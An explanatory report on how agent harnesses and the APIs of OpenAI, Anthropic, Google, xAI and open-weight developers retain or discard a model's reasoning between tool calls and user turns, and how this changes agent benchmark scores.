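# Keeping or discarding a model's reasoning between tool calls in agent evaluations

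## How an agent run handles a model's reasoning

A large language model reads a piece of text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate text before they answer, where they break the problem down and try out approaches. Developers call this text reasoning, thinking or chain of thought. It is often longer than the answer. In an example from OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), the o4-mini model generates 148 tokens when asked for a joke, and 128 of them are reasoning. Some developers return the reasoning as plain text. Others, including OpenAI, return a summary and an encrypted block that the customer's software can send back but cannot read.

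An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. To open a file or run a program, the model must write a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model its instructions and the user's message. If the model replies with a tool call, say to list the files in a directory, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of tool calls. A step is one call to the model, together with the result of any tool it invokes.

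The software that runs this loop is the harness, or scaffold. It calls the model, executes the tools and assembles each new request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the runs and grades them. What happens to the reasoning between steps depends on the agent harness.

### What the model reads at the next step

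A model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its weights do not change during a run, and its output depends only on the current prompt and random sampling. Each prompt therefore has to include the task, the earlier commands and their results. Codex resends all of this with each request, so its requests grow longer as the run goes on. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface through which programs call its models, can also keep the history on OpenAI's servers, so that the harness sends only a reference to it. The model still receives only what the server puts into the prompt.

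The model can't use anything the request leaves out, so it loses its earlier reasoning if that is omitted. In *Why we built the Responses API*, Coffey and Mital (2025) compare an older OpenAI interface, which drops reasoning between calls, to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room. The comparison slightly overstates the loss, because the tool results stay in the history and only the model's reasoning about them is dropped.

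*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential agent design, kept the model's reasoning in its context. It prompted the model to alternate thoughts, actions and observations in one running text. Thoughts did not affect the outside world, but they added to the context for later thoughts and actions. Reasoning models now return their reasoning separately. *Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows each reply arriving in three fields, for the reasoning, the visible text and the tool calls. A harness that copies only the visible text and tool calls into the next request deletes the reasoning, even if its programmer never considered whether to keep it.

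The developer MiniMax (2026) writes the two cases compactly in the report on its M2 models. Let H₁ be the history at the start: the instructions and the user's task, u. At step t the model reads Hₜ and writes reasoning rₜ and then an action aₜ, which is a tool call with any visible text beside it. The tool returns a result oₜ. With ⊕ for "add to the end", the next request contains

reasoning kept: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

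reasoning deleted: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Before the fourth step, the history with reasoning kept is (u, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, r₃, a₃, o₃), and the history with reasoning stripped is (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃). Stripping removes only the reasoning from earlier steps. At step 4 the model still writes its reasoning, r₄, and reads it while writing a₄, because both belong to the same call.

### A debugging run with and without its reasoning

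Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a billing program. The agent runs the test, opens the relevant file and searches the code. The table lists what the harness sends the model for the fourth step under each rule.

| Entry | Content | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Fix the failing test `test_due_date`. | sent | sent |
| r₁ | See the failure before changing anything. | sent | absent |
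| a₁ | Run `test_due_date`. | sent | sent |
| o₁ | Failed: expected 31 March, got 30 March. | sent | sent |
| r₂ | One day early. Find the code that computes the date. | sent | absent |
| a₂ | Open `dates.py`. | sent | sent |
| o₂ | `parse_date` returns midnight UTC. `to_local` converts a time to the office's time zone, New York. `due_date` calls both and keeps the day. | sent | sent |
| r₃ | The parser is fine. Midnight UTC is still the previous evening in New York, so the conversion loses a day and `due_date` should not convert. Check what else uses `to_local` before touching it. | sent | absent |
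| a₃ | Search the code for `to_local`. | sent | sent |
| o₃ | Two uses: `due_date`, and the audit log in `log.py`. | sent | sent |

The requests differ by three entries, of which only r₃ matters much. With r₃, the model only has to remove the conversion from `due_date` in the fourth step and leave `to_local` alone, since the audit log needs it. Without r₃, the model sees a failed test, a file, and a search with no stated purpose. All the evidence for the diagnosis is still in o₁ and o₂, but the model has to compare the dates, trace the time zone and rule out the parser again. It will probably succeed, but it may settle on a worse repair, such as adding a day to the result, which passes the test but produces wrong dates once the firm sets the program up for an office in Berlin.

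A coding agent's reasoning ordinarily includes observations, plans for the next actions and hypotheses about the cause of a bug, according to *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026). Discarding this reasoning can make the model repeat work, and an experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. The experimenters resumed an office task from a fixed intermediate state, once with the earlier reasoning and once without. Without it, the model wrote about four times as much new reasoning, and its score on a rule-based check still fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

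Deleting reasoning does less harm when the model has recorded its conclusion elsewhere. In DeepSeek's sample run, the model answers a question about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. It works out in its reasoning that tomorrow is 20 April, then writes that date into the arguments of its weather call, where it would survive deletion. A conclusion can also survive in a file. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* reports identical scores with and without the earlier reasoning once the relevant code was on disk, although the model without it again reasoned more, about two and a half times as much. In the billing example, the agent has not edited anything by step 4, so its conclusion is not yet recorded outside its reasoning.

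### Reasoning between calls and seeing earlier reasoning

Whether a model reasons between tool calls is easy to confuse with whether it can see its earlier reasoning. A model might reason once at the start and then issue a series of commands without reasoning further. Or it might reason again after every tool result, which is called interleaved reasoning, with or without access to its earlier reasoning. In the run in the last column of the table, the model interleaves its reasoning but cannot see any of its earlier reasoning.

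Developers define "interleaved thinking" differently. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, uses the term in its *Thinking Mode* guide for thinking between tool calls and after tool results, and calls sending earlier reasoning back "preserved thinking". MiniMax, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, includes "carrying that reasoning forward between steps" in its definition of interleaved thinking. If a benchmark report mentions only interleaved thinking, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the harness sent earlier reasoning back to the model. They can't tell from a log of the model's outputs either, because the log contains reasoning at every step in both cases.

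*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured the two things separately. In its tests, an agent in a toy file system has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and outputs the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which always contains enough information. Mouseli and Moayedi counted how often its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one.

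For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the rate was 22.8% without any reasoning. Reasoning before each command cut it by 20.9 percentage points, even though the harness deleted each piece of reasoning before the next step. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by a further 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping it did help when runs lasted sixteen steps instead of eight. The rate was then 1.7%, compared with 4.6% when the harness deleted it.

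So a model can gain a great deal from reasoning at each step but very little from rereading that reasoning later. This result may not extend far beyond this task, because the agent could rebuild any lost conclusion from a handful of short commands and announcements, whereas a diagnosis in a real code base may rest on thousands of lines of output. The models also put some of their reasoning in the visible text. In the runs that Mouseli and Moayedi used for a follow-up test, 72% of Qwen3-8B's replies included a short note of this kind, and a harness that strips only the reasoning field would still pass these notes back to the model.

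### Steps, user turns and two kinds of deletion

A user turn is everything from one user message to the next, and it may contain one step or hundreds. For example, Google's *Thought signatures*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, describes a user who asks the model to check a flight and book a taxi if it is late. That turn has three steps, in which the model calls the flight tool, calls the taxi tool and writes its answer. Gemini's message format also labels tool results "user", but under Google's definition a new turn starts only at a user message with ordinary content such as text. A program that checks only the label would therefore start a new turn after every tool call.

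The retention setting is the rule for which earlier reasoning goes into the next request. Two settings matter most:

- Step-level deletion removes all earlier reasoning before every call to the model, including reasoning from the current user turn.
- Turn-level deletion removes reasoning from finished user turns and keeps it inside the current one.

The last column of the billing table shows step-level deletion. Turn-level deletion would leave that run as it is in the "kept" column, because it would remove r₁ to r₄ only when the user sent a second message, and the user has sent only one. Turn-level deletion likewise has no effect on any benchmark task that consists of one instruction followed by a long stretch of work.

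Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) define turn-level deletion in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They divide the record of each user turn t into its reasoning cₜ and its actions and answer sₜ. Deletion replaces (cₜ, sₜ) with (⊥, sₜ), where ⊥ marks an empty slot, for every turn before the current one. All their experimental conditions keep the reasoning inside the current tool loop. They also tried an intermediate rule that applies deletion to only the first 40% of turns, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested rules that left the two most recent steps intact.

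Sources use "turn" to mean either a user turn or a single step. Li and colleagues, Bolin and Google mean a user turn. MiniMax, Mouseli and Moayedi, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues mean a step, and DeepSeek uses both meanings on one page. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, "turn-level deletion" means deleting all of the chosen content in a step rather than random tokens from it. "Turn-level thinking", in Z.ai's *Thinking Mode*, is a switch that turns reasoning on or off for each request and is unrelated to deletion. If a tool result begins a new turn in a paper, "turn" there means a step.

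### What a score measures

Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Similarly, when MiniMax describes how it trains its models, it counts everything outside the model's text generation, including context management, as environment. Deleting reasoning changes that environment but not the model, and it still changes the benchmark score. The deletion effect is the score with reasoning kept minus the score with reasoning deleted, in percentage points. A positive value means that deletion lowers the score.

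OpenAI's own figures suggest that preserving a model's reasoning can raise its score enough to change its ranking. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, through the newer interface, which preserves reasoning, than through the one that drops it. OpenAI had earlier found a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, from sending reasoning back to the model. Both figures come from pages that promote the newer interface. Neither page gives run counts or margins of error, or makes clear whether the gains are percentages or percentage points. In MiniMax's comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, six models score between 54.2 and 57.7, so a loss of three points would move the leader to fifth place.

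A harness that deletes reasoning may therefore understate a model's capability, and the error may go unnoticed because the run still finishes and receives a score. In the passage Willison quotes, MiniMax complains that many applications fail to send its model's reasoning back. Understating capability is most serious when people read a score as an upper limit, for instance when they want to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. Evaluators can't correct for the error by adding a fixed number of points, because some of the models that Li and colleagues tested lost tens of points when their reasoning was deleted, while others lost nothing or gained slightly.

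## Retention rules for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models

When a harness calls a closed model, it sends a list of messages to the developer's server, which turns them into the text the model reads. The server may remove reasoning that the harness sent back or add reasoning that it stored after an earlier call, so the developer partly controls what reasoning is retained. Retention depends on the model version, the interface the harness calls and, for some Claude models, the date the evaluator opened an account.

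None of the four developers gives customers the raw reasoning of its current models. They return an encrypted copy or keep one on their servers, and most also offer a readable summary. An agent needs the encrypted copy so that the server can decrypt it and put the original reasoning into the next prompt. Coffey and Mital report that OpenAI hides the original because it may contain hallucinations or harmful material, and because competitors could exploit it.

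### OpenAI's two interfaces

OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, returns each reply as a single message with fields for text and tool calls but none for reasoning, so the harness has no reasoning to send back. OpenAI's server does not carry the reasoning over either. Using Chat Completions therefore amounts to step-level deletion, whatever the harness's programmer intended. The format does not require this, since Google's version for its Gemini models attaches encrypted reasoning to the tool calls.

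OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, rules out tool calls through Chat Completions with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An old harness that uses Chat Completions therefore can't run an agent on either model, and this failure is hard to overlook. With a model such as GPT-5.5, the same harness would run normally but lose the reasoning at every step.

The newer Responses API returns a list of items, including reasoning items, in the order the model produced them. A harness can preserve the reasoning in two ways. The simpler way is to let OpenAI store each response and to pass the latest response's ID in the next request's `previous_response_id` field. The server then retrieves the earlier items, including the reasoning. OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days by default, according to its *conversation state* guide, so this method does not suit runs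 that an evaluator may want to resume months later.

Alternatively, the harness can keep the history itself. It sends back the original input and every output item in their original order, followed by the tool result. If OpenAI stores nothing, because the request sets `store` to false or the customer has a zero-retention agreement, each reasoning item contains an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In May 2025 a harness had to request this copy, but the API now includes it by default. According to OpenAI's cookbook article from May 2025, the server decrypts the returned copy in memory, uses it to generate the next response and then discards it.

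OpenAI tells programmers to return reasoning items along with the results of the tool calls they led to. Leaving them out sometimes causes an error. In *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports having to return the reasoning item by hand to avoid an error about a function call "without its required reasoning item". Such errors protect an evaluation only if the programmer responds by restoring the reasoning. In another thread, *Requests API does not support manual context management?*, a programmer had returned a reasoning item that OpenAI had never stored, and the server could not find it. The programmer fixed the error by turning the item into an ordinary assistant message, but the model can then read only the summary of its reasoning.

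A reasoning item can also be missing when the harness is working correctly. GPT-5.6 may write no reasoning on easy prompts, even at high effort settings, according to *Reasoning*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The reasoning token count in each response shows whether there was any reasoning to preserve.

### Earlier user turns in GPT-5 and GPT-6

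According to OpenAI's 2025 cookbook for o3 and o4-mini, the harness had to return the model's reasoning during a tool loop. Once the user sent a new message, the API ignored all earlier reasoning, even if the harness still sent it. OpenAI explained that it had trained these models to give their best output without reasoning from earlier turns.

This remained the default through GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, from that period, describes a conversation in which reasoning tokens are discarded while inputs and outputs carry over. The guide uses "step" for what this report calls a user turn, so readers might conclude that GPT-5.5 also lost its reasoning between tool calls. In the Responses API, it kept that reasoning.

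The default changed with GPT-5.6, whose models read the available reasoning from earlier user turns. The `reasoning.context` setting controls this with three values: `current_turn` restores the old rule, `all_turns` keeps reasoning from every turn, and `auto` selects the model's default. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports `all_turns`, but OpenAI states its default less plainly than that of GPT-5.6. Each response reports the mode that the server used. `all_turns` works only if the harness returns the earlier reasoning items or refers to stored ones.

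An evaluator who compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 on a benchmark with several user messages therefore changes both the model and the retention setting, unless they set GPT-5.6 to `current_turn`.

The change can matter even when a benchmark task has only one instruction, because some harnesses automatically send a user message such as "Continue" when a model replies with text instead of a tool call. That message starts a new user turn. In the billing example, suppose the agent announces its plan at step 4 instead of editing the file, and the harness sends such a message. By default, GPT-5.5 would then repair the code without r₁ to r₄, while GPT-5.6 would still have them.

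### Claude's signed thinking blocks

Anthropic's models return their reasoning in thinking blocks, each with a text field and a signature. Anthropic's *Thinking* guide explains that the text is always a summary written by a different model, and that the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. On Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and all the Claude 5 models, the text field is empty unless the caller requests a summary. A harness that filters out blocks without text therefore discards the reasoning in their signatures. A harness that keeps only blocks of the type `thinking` can also lose reasoning, because Anthropic sometimes encrypts reasoning for safety reasons and returns it under a second type, `redacted_thinking`.

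Inside a tool loop, the harness must return all these blocks unmodified. Anthropic treats the whole loop as one assistant turn, in which the model pauses mid-response to wait for a tool and needs its earlier reasoning to finish the response.

Reasoning between tool calls was optional at first in Claude models. In the older mode, extended thinking, the evaluator set a token budget and switched on interleaved reasoning by adding a special header to each request. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page, the API accepts this header for any model but ignores it where the model does not support it, so a successful request does not prove that the header worked. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how deeply to reason, and interleaving is automatic. Opus 4.7 and later models accept only the adaptive mode, except Mythos Preview, which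 accepts both.

The switch from extended to adaptive thinking also removed a safeguard. With extended thinking, the API rejects a request whose final assistant turn does not start with a thinking block, so a harness that strips all the blocks soon fails. Anthropic dropped this requirement for adaptive thinking so that programmers could continue conversations that began without reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page stresses that they should still return any blocks they have, but the server does not enforce this, so it is easy to omit them by accident. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once had a bug that kept dropping thinking blocks, and Anthropic's engineers found that the model carried on working but became forgetful and repetitive.

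If a harness changes the thinking mode between a tool call and its result, the API also disables thinking for that request without returning an error. The only sign is that the response has no thinking blocks.

For earlier user turns, Anthropic made the same move as OpenAI. The change began with Opus 4.5, but it reached the other model lines later:

- Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from every earlier user turn.
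- Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. The server strips the rest, even if the harness sends it.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 therefore follow different rules despite sharing a version number. A harness can override either default with a feature called thinking block clearing. Anthropic says that keeping the blocks doesn't hurt performance but gives no figures, and some of the open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested did slightly better without their earlier reasoning.

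### Progress notes that count as reasoning

Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes that a retry never refreshes an expired login token and that it is about to edit `auth.py`. Claude returns each update as a thinking block with its own signature, so a harness that deletes thinking blocks also deletes these updates. Qwen3-8B wrote its notes in its visible text, which the same rule would keep, so deleting thinking blocks may remove more information from Claude's context than from Qwen3-8B's.

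Evaluators can't fully disable thinking in Sonnet 5.5. Its lowest setting, `between_tools`, turns off the reasoning before the response but keeps the progress updates between tool calls. Inspect uses this setting when an evaluator asks for no reasoning, so the log still shows reasoning between tool calls. Those log entries are summaries of the progress updates, but the model reads the full updates at the next step if the harness returns the reasoning blocks unchanged.

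Opus 5.5 and the Fable models always have thinking switched on, so an evaluator who wants a baseline without any reasoning has to choose another model. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 allow thinking to be switched off at high effort or below. Even with thinking switched on, a model may skip it on a simple request.

### Edited histories and changes of model

Returning the reasoning is not always enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic now also check whether the history before it has changed. They do this to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's output. *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 Anthropic support article, explains that users could otherwise alter earlier messages to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning as readable text. Anthropic uses "preserved thinking" for the rules on which returned blocks the model can still use, while Z.ai uses the same term for sending earlier reasoning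 back.

These checks affect ordinary agent harnesses, many of which shorten old tool results to save space. Suppose the harness in the billing example cuts the long listing of `dates.py` in o₂ before the fourth step. This invalidates the diagnosis, r₃, because it comes after o₂, while r₁ and r₂ come before the edit and remain valid. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the server would drop r₃ and answer without it. With Claude Fable 5.2, the server would by default reject the request with a 400 (invalid request) error.

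OpenAI's check applies from GPT-6.2 on. Inserting or altering content triggers it, but deleting whole items does not by itself, so a harness that removes both a₁ and o₁ keeps its later reasoning. The response lists removed items and the reason for each in the `input_transformations` field. An evaluator who does not log this field will not notice the removals.

Anthropic's check covers the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message, and Anthropic advises only ever adding to a conversation. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's technical documentation, describes a setting that makes the server drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, since it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it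 applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The same harness could therefore work on Opus 5.5 for one team and fail for another.

Switching models in the middle of a run can also discard the earlier reasoning, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns an error when this happens. OpenAI drops reasoning when the harness switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. At Anthropic, only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning blocks, while more models can read blocks from older models. If a safety classifier stops the main model during a test of dangerous capabilities and a fallback model takes over, the fallback continues the task without the main model's reasoning. The result is then weak evidence of what either model could have done with the full history.

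Some encrypted reasoning can also be used only by the customer it was generated for. OpenAI removes reasoning items that come from another organisation, and blocks from the newest Claude models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If an outside evaluator resumes a run from another organisation's transcript, the model may be unable to use any of the reasoning blocks, even if the transcript contains all of them.

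### Google's thought signatures

Google enforces its requirement to send reasoning back more strictly than the others, at least in its older interface, `generateContent`. In that interface, Gemini returns its encrypted reasoning as a thought signature attached to part of the reply, usually a tool call. In its cloud documentation, Google compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning once the tool returns its result.

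With Gemini 3, each step of the current user turn must include the signature on its first tool call, or the server rejects the request with a 400 error. In the flight example, the third request must contain the signatures of both the flight call and the taxi call. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature, and the harness must send all the calls before any of the results. Google Cloud requires signatures even at the lowest thinking level, `MINIMAL`. Gemini 3 Pro Image is an exception, and models before Gemini 3 are checked less strictly.

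The check does not cover signatures on ordinary text, although Google warns that performance may suffer without them. It also does not cover finished user turns. Any user message with text starts a new turn, so an automatic "Continue" would exempt all the earlier steps, and a harness that had been losing signatures would stop getting errors.

Programmers can also bypass the check. Google accepts two dummy values in place of a real signature, including `skip_thought_signature_validator`, so that a harness can pass on tool calls from another model. Google describes this as a last resort that harms performance. A harness that inserts a dummy value whenever a signature is missing never triggers the error, and the model works without the reasoning.

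A harness can also lose a signature by discarding parts with empty text, because a signature in a streamed reply may arrive in such a part. Merging two parts of a reply can also break the link between a signature and its place in the reasoning. Google's own programming libraries avoid these problems if the harness appends each complete reply to the history.

Google's newer Interactions API returns reasoning as separate thought steps, each with a signature and sometimes a summary. By default, Google stores the history and the harness refers to it with `previous_interaction_id`, much as in OpenAI's Responses API. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide, a harness that stores the history itself must resend every thought step unchanged. The guide lists no error for omitting one, and the signature check from `generateContent` can't carry over unchanged because tool calls in the Interactions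 API have no signatures. Evaluators who move from `generateContent` should therefore not rely on a 400 error to reveal lost reasoning.

Most of Google's rules predate Gemini 4. The 400 error is documented for Gemini 3, and the *Gemini thinking* guide lists models only up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *Interactions API* page says all new models will launch on that interface, so its instruction to resend every thought step is the best available guide for a model such as Gemini 4 Argon. An evaluator can test whether Gemini 4 rejects an incomplete history by omitting the reasoning from one request.

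Google asks the harness to return all reasoning from earlier user turns as well. Its guides describe what to send but give less detail about what the server then puts into the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic publish which earlier reasoning goes into the prompt for each model, so an evaluator can be more certain of what the model saw in a multi-turn run on GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5 than in one on Gemini.

### Grok's encrypted reasoning

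xAI's interface for its Grok models resembles OpenAI's and is also called the Responses API. By default xAI stores prompts, reasoning and replies for 30 days, and a harness can continue a run by adding new messages to the stored history. A harness that stores the history itself has to save the encrypted reasoning and return it with the next request.

Harnesses used to have to request the encrypted reasoning. With Grok 4.7, xAI includes it in every reply from the Responses API. This removes one common cause of loss, but the harness can still fail to send the reasoning back. xAI says customers "can" return it to give the model more context, and refers them to a troubleshooting page for checking that their tool-calling requests include it. The word "can" suggests that a request without the reasoning still succeeds. Evaluators can't avoid the problem by switching reasoning off, because Inspect's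 documentation lists Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as models that always reason.

### The rules side by side

A table in Li and colleagues' paper of November 2026 summarises the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Parts of it do not match the developers' documentation:

- For Anthropic, the table has the server stripping old user turns. That is the rule for Sonnet 4.5 and older models, and the reverse of the default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on.
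- For OpenAI, it has the server keeping reasoning across user turns within a model's "lineage". This fits GPT-5.6 but not the default of GPT-5.5 and earlier models.
- For Google, it correctly notes that the server does not check old user turns.

APIs differ in whether they reject requests that omit the reasoning from the current tool loop. Gemini 3 rejects them in `generateContent`, Claude's extended thinking has a partial check, and Chat Completions and Claude's adaptive thinking accept them. Evaluators should therefore not count on an error to catch a harness that drops reasoning. Li and colleagues also write that providers reject such requests, which is only partly true, but this doesn't affect the scores in the paper because they ran open-weight models on their own servers.

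| Interface | What the harness receives | Inside a tool loop | Earlier user turns | If the harness leaves reasoning out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | No reasoning | Reasoning lost after every call | Lost | No error; no tool calls at all with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Reasoning items, stored or encrypted; summary on request | Return every item or use `previous_response_id` | Default: ignored up to GPT-5.5, kept in GPT-5.6; check the reported mode for GPT-6 | Error in some reported cases |
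| Anthropic, Messages API | Thinking blocks with encrypted reasoning; summary on request in recent models | Return every block unchanged | Default: kept from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 on; stripped in older models | Extended thinking: error if the final assistant turn lacks its opening block. Adaptive thinking: request can succeed |
| Google, `generateContent` (Gemini 3) | Thought signatures attached to parts of the reply; optional summary | Return the signature on the first tool call of each step | Google recommends returning them | 400 error for tool calls in the current user turn; otherwise none |
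| Google, Interactions API | Thought steps with signatures; optional summary | Resend every thought step or use `previous_interaction_id` | Same instruction | No error specified |
| xAI, Responses API | Encrypted reasoning, always included with Grok 4.7 | Use the stored history or return the encrypted reasoning | Stored history includes reasoning | Probably no error |

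## Retention rules for open-weight models

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own machines or rent it from a hosting company. The reasoning arrives as plain text, and the code that assembles the prompt is usually public, so the evaluator can check exactly what text the model receives, unlike with a closed model. But the reasoning can also be lost in more places, because the developer, the host and the harness each control part of the prompt.

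### How a chat template builds the prompt

The chat template, usually a short program that the developer ships with the weights, converts the harness's list of messages into the continuous text that the model reads. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) examines the template of Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025. With a template of this kind, each step of an agent run goes as follows:

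1. The harness sends the history. Each message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and an assistant message can have separate fields for its visible text, its tool calls and its reasoning.
2. The server passes the list to the template, along with the tool definitions and any switches that the harness has set.
3. The template searches backwards for the last message from the user, skipping tool results.
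4. It prints the messages in order, with markers between them. If an assistant message comes after that last user message, the template prints its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. If the message comes earlier, the template leaves the reasoning out.
5. It prints the marker that opens the next assistant message, and the model continues from there.
6. A program on the server, the reasoning parser, separates the new reasoning from the rest of the model's output and returns it in its own field.

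The harness then has to copy that field into its next request. Otherwise, the template has no reasoning to include, even if its rule is to keep reasoning.

Suppose the agent in the billing example has repaired the test and the user sends a second request. The table shows the text that two templates would produce from the same shortened history, with the tags described in words.

| Part of the prompt | Template that keeps all reasoning | Template that strips earlier turns |
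|---|---|---|
| First request | Fix the failing test `test_due_date`. | Fix the failing test `test_due_date`. |
| Tool call | (reasoning opens) The conversion to New York time loses a day. The audit log needs `to_local`, so change only `due_date`. (reasoning closes) Edit `dates.py`. | Edit `dates.py`. |
| Tool result | Edit saved. Test passed. | Edit saved. Test passed. |
| Answer | (reasoning opens) The test passes, so report back. (reasoning closes) Fixed. | Fixed. |
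| Second request | Payment reminders also go out a day early. | Payment reminders also go out a day early. |

The reminders probably have the same fault, and only the left-hand prompt still contains the diagnosis. The right-hand template follows Qwen3's rule and deletes reasoning from earlier turns when a new user request arrives, so the two prompts were identical until the second request.

Stripping reasoning also makes the server do more work. Servers save their computations for text they have already processed and reuse them up to the point where the next prompt differs. When the template removes reasoning, the server has to reprocess everything after the first removed piece.

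### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model discarded its reasoning when a second round of messages arrived. This works in a chat where each question stands alone, but in an agent run a tool result also starts a new round. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, R1's rule made the model reason through the whole problem again for each tool call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning while only tool results arrive and discards it when the user sends a new message.

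V4 also keeps reasoning across user messages if the conversation has tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that V3.2 wasted tokens in long agent tasks because it had to work out the state of the problem again after every new user message. V4's million-token context leaves room for the old reasoning. In conversations without tools, V4 still drops reasoning from earlier user turns, since DeepSeek sees little benefit in keeping it there. The report describes these rules in its chapter on post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools, which suggests that V4 was trained on conversations that followed them.

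DeepSeek's own API enforces the rule. The English edition of its guide makes retention depend partly on whether the model called a tool between two user messages. The newer Chinese edition, DeepSeek's *思考模式*, simplifies this:

- If a request offers tools, the harness must return the `reasoning_content` field of every earlier reply, even from turns in which the model called no tool. Otherwise the API returns a 400 error.
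- If a request offers no tools, the API ignores any earlier reasoning it receives.

This check is broader than Google's for Gemini 3, which covers only the current user turn. But DeepSeek's server performs the check, so an evaluator who runs the same weights elsewhere may get no error.

DeepSeek releases V4's weights without a standard template and instead supplies Python scripts that build the prompt. The scripts have a setting called `drop_thinking`, which is on by default, but they turn it off when the system or developer message defines tools. Agents therefore normally keep their reasoning, and `drop_thinking=True` in a configuration file doesn't show that an agent lost it. But if a harness describes its tools in ordinary prompt text instead of the tools field, the setting stays on and the scripts remove any reasoning that came before the last user message.

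### Qwen

Qwen3's template has no switch for keeping reasoning from earlier user turns. Hugging Face lists advantages of stripping it, including lower token use and less risk that old reasoning interferes with a new task. However, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 2–5% from keeping earlier reasoning, measured on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

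Qwen3.6, released in April 2026, added a switch called `preserve_thinking`, which makes the template print the reasoning from all earlier turns. It was off by default, according to the blog AI Beat (2026). Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, has it on by default for all workloads. Qwen says in the model card that this helps agents make consistent decisions, reduces repeated reasoning and lets servers reuse more of their saved computations. With the switch off, Qwen3.8 keeps only the reasoning since the latest user message.

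As with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, anyone who compares Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.8 at their defaults changes the retention setting along with the model.

The position of Qwen's `preserve_thinking` switch depends on where the model is hosted, which can cause mistakes when a harness moves from one service to another. On a server that the evaluator runs, the harness puts the switch inside a group of template options called `chat_template_kwargs`. On Qwen's own cloud service, the switch goes directly into the request's extra parameters.

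The name of the reasoning field can also affect whether reasoning is kept. Servers differ in which name they use, so Qwen's sample code checks for `reasoning_content` and, if that is missing, for `reasoning`. It then sends the text back under both names. A harness that supports only one name could lose all the reasoning on some servers, even with `preserve_thinking` on.

*Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a set of templates by an outside programmer, keeps the switch on by default on the grounds that Qwen trained Qwen3.8 with retained reasoning. That is consistent with Qwen's own default, but Qwen's model card does not describe the histories used to train the model.

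### MiniMax

MiniMax gives the simplest instruction of these developers, which is to keep all of the model's reasoning. Its M2 model writes its reasoning between tags in its ordinary output, and MiniMax warns in the model card that removing the reasoning from the history harms performance. In the company's own comparison (MiniMax, 2025), losses ranged from 2.2 points on one benchmark to 23 on another.

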